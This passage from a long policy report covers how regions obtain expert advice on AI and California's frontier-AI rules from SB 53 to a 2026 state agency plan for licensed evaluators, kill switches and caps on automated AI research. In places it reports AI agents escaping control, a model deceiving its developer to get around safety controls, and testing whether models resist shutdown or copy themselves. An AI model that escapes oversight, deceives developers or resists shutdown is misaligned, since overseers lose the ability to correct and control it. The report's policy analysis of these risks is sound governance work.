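They also need a lawyer, because national law may override a regional rule. In June 2025, Government Technology reported that Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's spending bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Klaus and Polsky (2023), in *Subnational Practices in AI Policy*, found that most regional officials looked to national and international frameworks for guidance but did not yet influence them. California has since become an exception, and New York and Illinois have laws similar to its SB 53.

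SB 53 also gives California information from developers that most regions lack. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the California Legislature exempted those reports from its public records law. Officials in a province without a similar reporting requirement see only what a company publishes and what its sales staff send them. They have the most leverage just before they sign a contract, and buying jointly with other authorities, a practice that Klaus and Polsky recorded, increases it.

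### Hearings and personal contacts

Every legislature can already get expert advice through committee hearings. A committee chair schedules a hearing on a bill, staff choose witnesses, each witness speaks for a few minutes and answers questions, and the committee amends the bill or votes on it. This can take as little as a week or two and costs hardly anything beyond staff time. Between hearings, legislators also phone people they know for advice.

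Surveys suggest that the people who bring research to state legislators are seldom scientists. Jonathan Purtle and colleagues asked American state legislators in 2017 where they got research on mental health and addiction, and 475 replied. About half named advocacy organisations, about half named legislative staff, and fewer named universities. For "Power of Information" (2002), Richard Sorian and Terry Baugh surveyed 292 state policymakers who worked on health. Many felt overwhelmed by the amount of material they received, and they wanted short summaries on the issues they were currently debating. Karen Bogenschneider and colleagues interviewed more than 100 legislators in Indiana and Wisconsin for a 2019 article and found that members who knew the evidence earned their colleagues' trust and could persuade them more easily.

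All three studies are American, none is about AI, and fewer than one in five of the legislators whom Purtle's team contacted took part. The surveys also relied on what legislators were willing to admit, so lobbyists may matter more than the results show. But the studies agree well enough to be useful, and they suggest that a scientist who wants to reach a state legislator should probably send two pages to the legislator's aide in the week of the debate.

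Legislators also learn from one another. Starting in 2023, James Maroney, a state senator in Connecticut, brought together members of dozens of state legislatures for calls about AI with outside experts. One of the legislators, Robert Rodriguez, sponsored the AI law that Colorado passed in May 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank whose supporters include technology companies, helped run the group.

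The usual weakness of committee hearings is that staff who have a week to find witnesses invite people they have already met. Companies and campaign groups pay people to be in the capital, where they can meet staff, while a university researcher may live three hours away and have a class to teach. A committee can improve its hearings at almost no cost by keeping a list of independent experts who have agreed in advance to testify by video.

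### Chief scientists and standing councils

A chief scientist gives a minister a single point of contact for scientific advice. When the minister's office asks a question, the chief scientist finds two or three researchers who know the answer, and the office receives a short note within days. Larger questions go to a council, which may take months. The government pays for a full or partial salary, a small office, and the council's expenses.

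Scotland appointed its first chief scientific adviser, Anne Glover, in 2006. She later held the European post that environmental groups campaigned to abolish. The Scottish job is part-time, and its holders usually keep their university posts. This keeps them in touch with research and makes the job cheaper, but a small government has nobody to take over when the adviser leaves. After Muffy Calder stepped down at the end of 2014, the post was vacant for more than a year.

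Quebec combined the role of chief scientist with research funding. Rémi Quirion, a neuroscientist who became the province's first chief scientist in 2011, also chaired the boards of its research funds. He could therefore find an expert on almost any subject, though a researcher who hopes for a grant may hesitate to tell the chairman that he is wrong. For advice on AI, the government turned to Quebec's innovation council. In 2023 the economy minister asked the council to lead a public discussion of how the province should govern AI, and in February 2024 it recommended a framework law. The council took less than a year, which is quick for such a body but slow compared with the development of frontier AI.

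South Australia shows how easily an advisory council can end up working on policy for science. The state government set one up in 2002 to advise it on strengthening local research and innovation. In 2011 the council began focusing on helping industry adapt, and by 2015, under its third name, it was overseeing the state's plan for investing in science. The chief scientist recommended its members and a minister approved them. They may have done this work well, but a health minister who wanted to know whether an AI system misreads X-rays would have been asking a body with a different job. A government can check whether its own council has the same problem by counting how many of last year's questions came from ministers outside the science department.

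### Lombardy's forum

In November 2016 Lombardy, the Italian region around Milan, passed a law creating a Regional Forum for Research and Innovation, whose ten members specialise in the relationship between science and society. The regional executive drafts a three-year research programme, the Forum gives its opinion and makes proposals, and the elected regional council votes on the programme.

Regione Lombardia's *Call di raccolta delle candidature per la costituzione del Foro regionale*, the notice inviting candidates for the second Forum, sets out the rules for membership. A technical committee compares the applicants' records and draws up a shortlist, from which the executive appoints the members. They serve for three years at €30,000 a year each, meet at least four times a year, and lose their seats if they miss more than two meetings in a row without a good reason. Members of the previous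 Forum may not apply. This makes it harder for members to become comfortable insiders, but it also means each new Forum has to learn the job from the beginning.

The Forum costs €300,000 a year in fees, or €75,000 a meeting if it meets only four times, although its members also write opinions between meetings. About 150 people applied for the ten places on the first Forum, according to Regione Lombardia's *Regional Law 29/2016*, and one of those appointed was David Guston, an American scholar of technology assessment. The members were appointed in December 2017, thirteen months after the law.

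Later steps were slow too. The executive drafted the 2021–2023 research programme with the Forum's support and approved it in August 2021 (Consiglio regionale della Lombardia, 2021). The elected council passed it that October, when the first of the programme's three years was nearly over. The council passed the 2024–2026 programme in September 2024 by 44 votes to 19. Samuele Astuti, an opposition member, complained that it had taken too long to prepare and contained a bit of everything without clear priorities (VareseNews, 2024). The majority rejected the opposition's proposed goals on the use and effects of AI.

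By then the executive had already sought advice on AI elsewhere. In April 2024 it convened a working group of more than 100 experts, chaired by the regional minister for universities, research and innovation, to help Lombardy seize the opportunities AI offers, according to VareseNews' *Via al tavolo tecnico lombardo sull’intelligenza artificiale, stanziati 30 milioni* (2024). Ministers have to consult any advisory body that exists by law on the subjects the law names, but they can set up a more convenient group for the rest.

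The second Forum's term ended in December 2025. Regione Lombardia's March 2026 bill, *Disposizioni in materia di ricerca, innovazione e intelligenza artificiale*, would repeal the 2016 law and replace the Forum with a scientific committee of five, at €150,000 a year. Representatives of universities, research bodies, businesses, unions and local authorities would sit on a separate, unpaid body chaired by a minister. Halving the number of experts may do little harm, since a smaller group can meet more easily. The change in who receives the advice is more worrying. The Forum sends its opinions to both the executive and the elected council, but the new committee would report to the executive, which would then update the council once a year on the committee's work. Critics such as Astuti would probably learn of an awkward opinion too late to use it in a debate.

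### Volunteers in Liverpool and councillors in Canterbury

Liverpool City Region, which has 1.6 million residents and an elected mayor, recruits volunteers to advise it on AI and pays only their travel expenses. Public Sector Executive's *City region seeks experts to shape future of artificial intelligence* describes the call for people with experience of AI or of services such as health and transport. The advisers serve for two years, meet every quarter and help write a long-term AI strategy. They also support Tiffany St James, the first regional chief AI officer in the United Kingdom.

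In Apolitical's *How Liverpool City Region is turning AI strategy into real-world impact*, St James explains how ideas reach the volunteers. She started from the mayor's manifesto and the authority's plans, chose to focus on education, health and social care, and transport, and looked for persistent problems in each. She asks of every proposal whether it would help many people, whether the service has the staff and money for it, and whether it could spread beyond the region. The volunteers help set the priorities, meeting for two hours a quarter.

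That comes to 16 hours over a two-year term. In that time a good volunteer can spot a bad idea but cannot test a supplier's claims, and St James and her colleagues will have made most of the choices before the meeting starts. Volunteers are still useful because they can ask questions. For example, the region paid for 45 primary schools to try AI that adapts lessons to each child, and St James reports a 12% rise in attainment between September and December 2025. Children usually make some progress in an autumn term anyway, so a volunteer should ask how much attainment rose in similar schools without the software. The authority cannot order schools to keep using it, because its own responsibilities are growth, energy and transport, and it has to persuade the bodies that run other services.

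In New Zealand, the elected members of Canterbury's regional council learn about AI through a working group of their own. Digital Watch's *AI working group revived by New Environment Canterbury of New Zealand* reports that a councillor, Joe Davies, chairs the group, which will meet up to four times a year, mostly in public, and report to a council committee. This is an inexpensive way to prepare politicians for decisions they will have to make anyway. Local developers and AI start-ups may present their work, and nearly all of them will have something to sell, so the group should invite a critic to each of those sessions. The council had to re-establish the group after the last one ended with the previous council's three-year term. A region that wants such a group to last can write it into the council's standing rules.

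### A rapid report from an academy

Small regions often ask the same questions, so one group of experts can advise many of them at once. A full study by the US National Academies usually takes well over a year, partly because a large committee has to agree on every recommendation. The academies also publish shorter documents called rapid expert consultations. Four specialists wrote the one on AI, *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (Ghani, Langston and colleagues, 2025). They took responsibility for the content themselves, so they did not need a committee's agreement. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency, sponsors the network that produced the document, so states and cities could use it free of charge.

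*Report Offers Guidance for Government on AI Adoption*, an article in Government Technology, covers an online seminar in August 2025 in which authors presented their report on AI adoption to officials. They advised officials to work out what problem a tool should solve and who will use it, to vet it before buying, and to measure whether it works. One author, Nathan McNeese, told agencies to "be hesitant to implement artificial intelligence". Another, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, called AI systems potentially useful and "quite often, unreliable".

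Advice written for every state and city has to be general, which is the most common reason this route fails. An official choosing between two chatbots will not find the answer in it. San José, California, has gone further by rating each proposed tool as low, medium or high risk according to its purpose, the data it needs, its effect on privacy and how much people supervise it. A tool that translates council meetings is low-risk because the meetings are already public. Police body cameras would probably need much closer vetting.

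San José helped found the GovAI Coalition, a network of about 850 public agencies that share policies and purchasing documents. A small region can start with these and spend its own money on testing AI products with local users. It should still read the documents critically, because the coalition's members include people from the private sector.

### Scientists who work in government offices

Officials can put follow-up questions to a scientist who works alongside them, which they cannot do with a written report. The best-known American programme for placing scientists in government below the national level is run by the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit that the state legislature created by a unanimous vote in 1988. Since 2009 it has placed more than 200 scientists, all with doctorates, in the legislature and state agencies. According to CCST, fellows spend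 the first month of the year-long fellowship training and the rest as full-time staff, analysing evidence alongside ordinary office duties. The 2026 fellowship offered a salary of $68,640 and let applicants choose AI as one of their subjects.

In New York, science policy fellows work inside the state government for two years. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Second cohort of Science Policy Fellows will serve in key advisory roles* announced six fellows for posts in agencies and the legislature, in a programme that received $5 million from the Simons Foundation. Connecticut's academy of science and engineering runs a smaller scheme with fellowships on single subjects, such as reducing emissions from buildings.

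A fellow can brief a legislator the same afternoon, which no panel can do. The main drawback is that fellows are junior, and those who stay for one year leave just as they have learned whom to ask. The programmes in all three states also share a funder, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, according to CASE's *Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering Expands the Science and Technology Policy* and the other two organisations. If the foundation changed its priorities, all three state governments could lose scientists in the same year.

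### California's two AI science advisers

In 2026 CCST began placing senior scientists too. The first was the climate researcher Andrew Jones, announced in January as adviser to the state's natural resources secretary with support from the Moore Foundation (CCST, 2026). Two AI advisers started in June. Michael Chen works in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which leads the state's disaster response, and Justin Norman works in the California Department of Technology.

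CCST advertised the posts in April and filled them in about two months. CCST's *AI Science Advisor* (2026) lists pay of $190,000 to $220,000 a year, roughly the cost of three fellows. The term was to run from May 2026 to June 2027 and could be extended if there was money and the department still needed the adviser. Each adviser joins the department's senior staff and attends their meetings. CCST also places less senior specialists, called Senior AI Fellows, in the same two departments, according to its *Program Associate (AI Science Residency Program)*.

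According to CCST (2026), the council, not the state, employs both advisers and places them in their departments under a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement with each department. In his daily work, Chen reports to Matthew Sage, commander of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and works closely with Cal OES's team on cyber policy. Norman advises the senior leaders of his department.

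Chen covers serious AI incidents, cyber defence, and the risks of developers using their own models internally, including sabotage by AI agents and the automation of AI research. He expects to review developers' assessments of these risks and help write the state's emergency plans. When a developer reports an incident under SB 53, he can read the confidential report, question the company and tell Sage within hours whether the state should respond. But CalMatters notes that the law requires reports only of incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A developer may therefore not have to report that its agents escaped if nobody was hurt.

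Norman works at a slower pace. He studies how changes in AI affect the definitions and thresholds in California's AI safety law, SB 53, such as those that determine which models count as frontier models. The law requires his department to recommend updates to the legislature every year, starting by January 2027. He contributes to these recommendations, and legislators decide whether to amend the law.

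Advisers employed by an outside body have some protection. A British home secretary could dismiss David Nutt from his post in a day, but a Californian official who disliked Chen's advice would have to take the matter up with CCST. The official could still stop inviting him to meetings, or say next spring that the department no longer needs an adviser, and neither step would attract much attention. CCST also has a reason to keep the departments happy, because its programme cannot run without places to send people.

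The advisers' other ties can also create conflicts of interest. Chen came from METR, where he advised leading AI developers on their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and he may now have to judge how well those frameworks work. That experience is a large part of his value to the state, but he should leave judging any framework he helped to write to somebody else. According to CCST's *AI Science Advisor to the California Department of Technology* (2026), candidates for Norman's post could also apply for an exchange arrangement that would keep them closer to their existing institution. An adviser on such an exchange might have to comment on that institution's donors or partners.

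CCST did not name a funder when it announced the AI posts, although it named the Moore Foundation in its January announcement. Much of the funding for AI safety research comes from people who made fortunes in technology, so readers will want to know who funds these posts. CCST could answer most doubts by publishing the funding source and both memoranda.

Chen and Norman give their advice in private, so nobody outside the departments can see whether they act as the "honest broker" the job advertisements ask for. In September 2026 Governor Newsom gave Cal OES and the agency above Norman's department until mid-November to recommend changes to the state's AI laws. Both advisers had by then been in their posts for about three months, whereas a new panel would have needed much of the time to learn how the departments work. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety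 framework is getting even stronger* (2026) credits four outside experts and Cal OES as a whole, so readers cannot tell what Chen or Norman contributed. A short annual list of the questions they answered, with the secrets removed, would help legislators decide whether to renew the posts.

Norman also joined a department with new leaders. StateScoop reports that its chief information officer and the state's chief technology officer had both left by April. The turnover may have made it easier for him to find a role, but an embedded adviser can quickly lose influence when the leaders change again.

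### Borrowing a national or international assessment

A region with no money to commission its own expert advice can still use work that other governments have paid for. In a week, one official can pick out the parts of a large assessment that concern the region's services, check which findings are out of date, and write two or three pages for the minister.

The International AI Safety Report is the obvious source on frontier models, but it recommends no policies, so officials have to work out what its findings mean for a hospital or a police force. Borrowing from existing reports usually goes wrong at this step, when an official in a hurry copies the summary and the minister receives a description of global problems without a decision to make.

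A regional government can get advice by telephoning its country's representative on an international expert panel. In Australia, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names Liming Zhu, of the national science agency CSIRO, as the country's representative on the report's expert advisory panel. A state official in Adelaide could ask him which findings have changed since publication and which Australian researchers know the subject. Most countries that nominated someone to the panel have a similar representative, whom officials can consult for free.

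### Choosing a route

The right route depends mainly on how long the government can wait. In an emergency, it can use only people who are already in post and whose contact details it has. For a ten-year plan, it has time for a council's slower deliberation and should include citizens, because such a plan depends at least as much on what residents want as on what AI can do. The costs below come from the Californian and Italian examples, and a smaller region could often pay less.

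| Situation | First route | What to add | Time and rough cost | What usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An urgent incident, such as an AI-assisted attack on a water supplier | A resident adviser or chief scientist already in post | Calls to the national cyber agency and the developer | Hours. About $200,000 a year for a senior adviser | The post is vacant, or the developer does not answer |
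| A draft law, such as limits on chatbots for children | A fellow or adviser in the legislature, then a hearing | A lawyer who checks national law, and witnesses with no stake in the bill | Two to eight weeks. About $70,000 a year for a fellow | Companies and campaign groups supply all the witnesses |
| A purchase, such as an AI tutor for schools | An academy's guidance and documents that other agencies share | A local pilot with a comparison group, and volunteers who question the supplier | Days to read the guidance, which is free, and a few months for the pilot | Officials treat general guidance as approval of a particular product |
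| A ten-year plan for AI in public services | A standing council, or a forum created by law | A citizens' assembly, and international assessments to update the plan each year | Nine months to a year. €150,000 to €300,000 a year in members' fees | The plan arrives late or turns into a plan for research funding |

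## California's two expert panels on AI, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 California has twice used a temporary panel for advice on what to require of the companies that build frontier AI. The first panel reported in June 2025, and much of its advice became law within four months. The second, made up of four experts, advised a state agency on stricter rules in autumn 2026. The agency published its recommendations on 18 November, and lawmakers have not yet voted on them.

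### The veto and the 2025 report

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have required developers of frontier models to write safety plans before training, be able to shut their models down, and submit to outside audits. Several of the largest developers fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Homeland Security News Wire reports that he objected that the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, and that small models could be just as dangerous.

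Newsom then asked three people to lead a group that would work out better rules: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, head of the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the state's supreme court. Li had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. She also ran an AI start-up, World Labs, whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had campaigned against the bill. So the bill's supporters had reason to expect a report that justified the veto.

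The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and gave the public about three weeks to comment. It wanted independent outsiders to evaluate advanced models, and suggested that lawmakers consider protecting whistleblowers and creating a way to report dangerous capabilities to the government. Campaigners for regulation were pleasantly surprised, as the title of TCAI's *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report* suggests. CalMatters reported that Wiener praised the draft and said it might influence SB 53, a more modest bill he had introduced. Li's role may have helped him, because opponents of SB 1047 could hardly dismiss the advice as the work of that bill's supporters.

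*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out in its final version on 17 June. It lists 23 authors, who wrote independently rather than on behalf of their universities. The final version included new evidence from the three months when the draft was out for comment. During that time, Anthropic said that its Claude 4 models might be able to help terrorists make biological weapons, and OpenAI's o3 reportedly outperformed 94% of virologists on one test.

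Nobody has data on a catastrophe caused by AI, so Bommasani and colleagues combined research on current models with simulations and historical cases. Tobacco and oil companies knew more about the harm their products did than outsiders could check. The engineers who designed the early internet made security choices that later proved hard to reverse, another example of Collingridge's control dilemma. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should "trust but verify". Developers would design their own safety practices, since they know the technology best, but would have to disclose them and let outsiders check them.

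The report covers only general-purpose models and does not directly address jobs, the environment or data centres, according to the *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. It also does not argue "for or against any particular piece of legislation", as quoted in *California takes another crack at regulating AI*. This neutrality made it useful to both Newsom, who had vetoed a bill, and Wiener, who was rewriting one.

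### From the report to SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes developers' duties since the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares those duties with the panel's advice.

| Subject | What the panel recommended | What SB 53 requires | Result |
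|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developers disclose how they acquire data, how they keep models safe and secure, how they test them and what effects the models have after release | Large developers publish a safety framework. Developers also publish a report on each new frontier model, and large ones include their safety assessments | Mostly adopted, without the disclosures on data and later effects |
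| Incident reporting | A system for reporting harmful events to the government | Developers tell the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Adopted, with a narrow definition of an incident |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection for people who report dangers | Protection for certain employees | Adopted but narrowed. A version from July 2025 also covered contractors |
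| Outside testing | Independent evaluation of models | Large developers say how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any | Dropped. An earlier version required audits from 2030 |
| Which companies the law covers | Thresholds based on risk and on how widely people use a model, as well as on size | Companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Changed |

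Lawmakers dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold "to address opposition concerns", according to California Assembly staff. The panel had given a good reason for outside testing, namely that developers do not always volunteer what they know. Jackson notes that METR complained of limited access as early as 2024. Without the audits, SB 53 relies mainly on what companies publish about themselves, on whistleblowers, and on fines of up to $1 million per violation for false statements or missing reports. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

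Newsom had complained that SB 1047 singled out models for their size, and the panel agreed that size alone was a poor criterion. SB 53, which he signed, still depends on size. Legislators may have preferred it because a company can calculate it before training starts, while nobody knows how risky or popular a model will be until it exists. SB 53 also requires much less of the companies it covers, so a poorly chosen threshold does less harm.

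In November 2026 three of the panel's authors, including Cuéllar, and ten other researchers wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026). They defend SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because it produces the information that later laws will need. They also accept that California has to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government hears of serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

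### Four questions in 59 days

Legislators took up outside testing of AI again in 2026. Their bills reached Newsom that September, as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents alarmed the public. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify independent verification organisations, private bodies with enough expertise to review AI models for safety risks. It became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. A 2025 version that the California Senate analysed would also have let people report an auditor's misconduct to the state. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both bills. The two laws help build a supply of qualified inspectors but leave open whether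 developers must allow inspections.

Newsom took up that question on 18 September. In Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, he told the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to complete its first tasks for the auditor register by 1 December 2027. He also gave the agency 59 days, until 16 November 2026, to consult national experts and the state's emergency office and report on whether at least four changes to the law would be technically feasible and effective:

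1. Large developers would have to let verification organisations work inside their laboratories and carry out regular audits.
2. An independent organisation would have to verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file.
3. Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and an independent organisation would keep checking that it worked.
4. The incidents that companies must report would include losses of control like the recent ones.

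This mandate was much more specific than the one Newsom gave Li's panel. An expert could start work on it immediately, and a reader can check whether the agency answered the questions. But each question also contained a proposal that Newsom evidently favoured, and some of these proposals had been in the bill he vetoed in 2024. An open question, such as how to reduce the risk of losing control of a model, might have produced alternatives he had not thought of, although the words "at least" allowed the agency to add some.

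Newsom named four experts on 23 September, when 54 days remained. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) describes their work. Jason Goldman led product teams at Google and Twitter and was the White House's first chief digital officer. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, studies how law can govern AI. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, ran the White House science office under President Biden. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, advised the US government's AI Safety Institute.

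None of the four is mainly an AI engineer, although Newsom had asked about technical feasibility. His office said the panel would consult technical researchers, and the emergency office had its own AI science adviser by then. Hadfield was already well known for proposing in 2019, with Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies, an idea close to SB 813. She knew the subject better than almost anyone, but the panel would have been better balanced with a critic of private oversight.

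### What the state recommended

The agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, supports some version of all four changes and in places goes well beyond them.

The agency recommended continuous oversight by state-licensed evaluators. According to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the evaluators would have full access to a company's people and information, and the state would see their findings unredacted. Under this arrangement, Anthropic could still have removed evidence from the public version of METR's report, but not from the state's version.

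The agency also suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Pollution auditing offers good evidence that such pressure matters. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues let some factories go on choosing and paying their own auditors. For others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution. However, Gujarat had plenty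 of auditors to assign, and few organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

In his second question, Newsom assumed that verification organisations would decide which standards were adequate. The agency wanted the state to set minimum standards. Wiblin explains that companies would have to prove they met these standards, and that a court could bar companies that failed to do so from developing their models further. This puts more of the responsibility on officials whom voters can indirectly remove, but the state would need staff who can tell good standards from bad ones.

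The recommended kill switch is a rehearsed procedure. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that a company would work out with its cloud suppliers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access to the model. Independent testers would check whether the model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The company would be expected to act first, but if danger were imminent and it could not or would not contain it, the state could order a shutdown. The order would stay in force while the company challenged it in court. This state power goes beyond what Newsom had asked about, which was only a switch for companies to build. The agency acknowledged that a model already running on outside servers is hard to disable, and it treated a complete shutdown as a last resort.

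The agency wanted companies to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. SB 53 already covers some harmless incidents, such as a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but escapes like the one at OpenAI could fall outside it. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face lasted four days, so a report within 48 hours might have reached the state before the attack ended. But under SB 53 the time runs from the day the company discovers an incident, so a short deadline helps only if the company notices quickly, and OpenAI's monitoring missed this one.

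Newsom's order included no question about AI that designs AI, although he issued it partly because people in the industry had called for pacing development. The agency recommended that companies report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much of it AI systems use to do AI research. The state would gain the authority to cap that share if the risk became unacceptable. Lawmakers would need to define AI research carefully, or a company could avoid the cap by calling the work something else. Even with a careful definition, a company could expand its automated research by buying more chips. If the cap were 20%, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for automated research. If it bought another 100,000 chips, it could double that research and still comply. Limiting the amount of computing power used, rather than the share, would prevent this, though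 the state would have to revise the limit as chips and methods improved.

The agency also wanted to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which would restore part of what lawmakers cut from SB 53. A surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to evaluators would help fund CalCompute, a public computing service planned under SB 53.

### What the experts wrote and what others claimed

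| | The 2025 panel | The 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Nearly nine months from the veto to the final report | 59 days allowed. The report came out two days after the deadline |
| Size | Three leaders and 20 other authors | Four advisers |
| Mandate | Develop "workable guardrails" for generative AI | Help assess four possible changes to the law, and others if useful |
| Public comment | About three weeks on a full draft | The order did not provide for any |
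| Authorship | The experts, under their own names | A state agency, after consulting the experts and the emergency office |
| Political setting | After a veto, while Congress considered blocking state AI laws | After AI agents had attacked companies, in the governor's last months in office |

The faster process suited a subject that changes so much in nine months, but outsiders had no draft to correct. A two-week comment period would have used a quarter of the time, but the agency could have published a five-page outline in October and asked developers, evaluators and residents what was wrong with it. Even in 2025, the consultation was narrower than Newsom's office suggested. The Governor of California's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* refers to "robust public participation", but the best-documented part is feedback from more than 60 experts.

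A bigger problem is confusion over who wrote the November recommendations. News reports often describe them as the panel's own, but the Governor of California says the Government Operations Agency developed the report in consultation with the four experts and the emergency office. Outsiders can't tell whether Nelson or Reich supports a cap on automated research, or whether any of the four argued against it. Each expert could settle this by publishing a page on where they agree and disagree.

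Newsom and his officials also made claims that go further than either report. Newsom wrote in the order that SB 53 "built on the recommendations" of Li's panel, which is true of transparency but doesn't mention that the law left out audits. Nick Maduros, who heads the Government Operations Agency, said that California does not have to choose between safety and innovation. That may be true of incident reports, but it is harder to believe of a cap meant to slow some research.

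Supporters overstated the recommendations too. *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026), a round-up of praise from the governor's office, reports that Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI welcomed what it calls a ban on recursive self-improvement. The agency had proposed a power to hold in reserve, and wrote, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

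### Objections from industry and from campaigners

Technology companies do not share one position. In 2025 Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called SB 53 burdensome and "untethered to measurable standards". State standards like those the agency now proposes would meet his second complaint, though they would probably add to the burden. Adam Kovacevich of the industry group Chamber of Progress said of the September order that "it doesn't really do very much", since it created no kill switch and only asked experts to think about one (KALW's *Some AI experts argue Newsom executive order falls short on oversight* (2026)). He was right about what the order did, but California has never shut down an AI model and should find out how to do so before it writes a law.

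Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the November report on the company's behalf for moving the discussion of independent evaluation forward. Nothing suggests that he had the job in mind when he co-led the 2025 panel, which recommended more scrutiny of companies like Anthropic than lawmakers were willing to impose. But such moves are common in a small field. Among the 13 people who wrote *Trust but Verify*, Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic and Michael Chen to the state's emergency office. One of their outside advisers has joined OpenAI. A governor who appoints the next panel could ask members to wait a year before working for a company that their advice affects.

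People who want stronger rules mostly like the agency's plan but fear it will come too late. Wiblin calls it much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose, but thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin as soon as the summer of 2027. AI Special Session's *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety* urges lawmakers to cap automated research at once, because it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear. The case for this is good if the cap is easy to lift, but the state does not yet know how much computing power each company uses for automated research, so it would have to guess at the limit. A sensible compromise would require companies to report the first figures within weeks and set a date by which the state must either impose a cap or explain why not.

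Other critics are more concerned that the agency dealt only with catastrophic risk and did not explore discrimination by automated systems, job losses or harm to children. People who worked on the recommendations told CalMatters that once California has accredited auditors for catastrophic risks, it will be easier to evaluate models for other harms. Newsom had also signed dozens of bills in September to protect children, workers, people who live near data centres and others. The omission is therefore defensible in California, but a region that copied only this report would have little guidance for its schools.

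### The dispute with the federal government

Some opponents think states should not regulate frontier AI at all. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI rules in 2025, the ban's sponsors argued that one national framework would be better than a patchwork. The patchwork has since grown, with more than 600 AI bills in 47 states by September 2026, up 24% in a year. A developer has 15 days to report an incident to California but 72 hours to report one to New York.

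Defenders of federal authority can also argue that it is undemocratic for California, home to about one American in nine, to make decisions that could affect the rest of the country. If the state ordered a company to shut down a model, a hospital in Ohio might lose access to it, and Ohio voters could not remove the official who gave the order.

Li's panel had replied that carefully targeted state rules could align with those elsewhere and still leave room for federal action, as Government Technology reports. Such alignment works well for paperwork, and SB 53 allows the state to accept incident reports that a company makes under an equivalent federal rule. An emergency shutdown is harder to align because a company may be unable to confine it to one state. But Congress has passed no comparable law, and President Trump has called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". For now, no federal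 official has a clear legal duty to stop an escaped model. California could answer much of the objection by specifying in its law that the shutdown power lapses once a federal agency has a similar one.

Since the Senate rejected the proposed ban, the dispute has moved towards the courts. Wiblin expects companies to argue that California is regulating beyond its borders, compelling speech, or shutting down property without due process. Earlier rulings are mixed. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a Californian rule on how farmers keep pigs, although most pork sold in the state comes from elsewhere. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a state law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech and disinformation, because it probably compelled speech. A duty to publish opinions about risk might be vulnerable for the same reason, while a duty to report facts about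 an incident looks safer. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago could seize rotten poultry without a prior hearing as long as the owner could sue afterwards. The agency's emergency shutdown order follows a similar pattern, though a mistaken shutdown would cost far more than a mistaken seizure of poultry.

### A governor with a campaign in view

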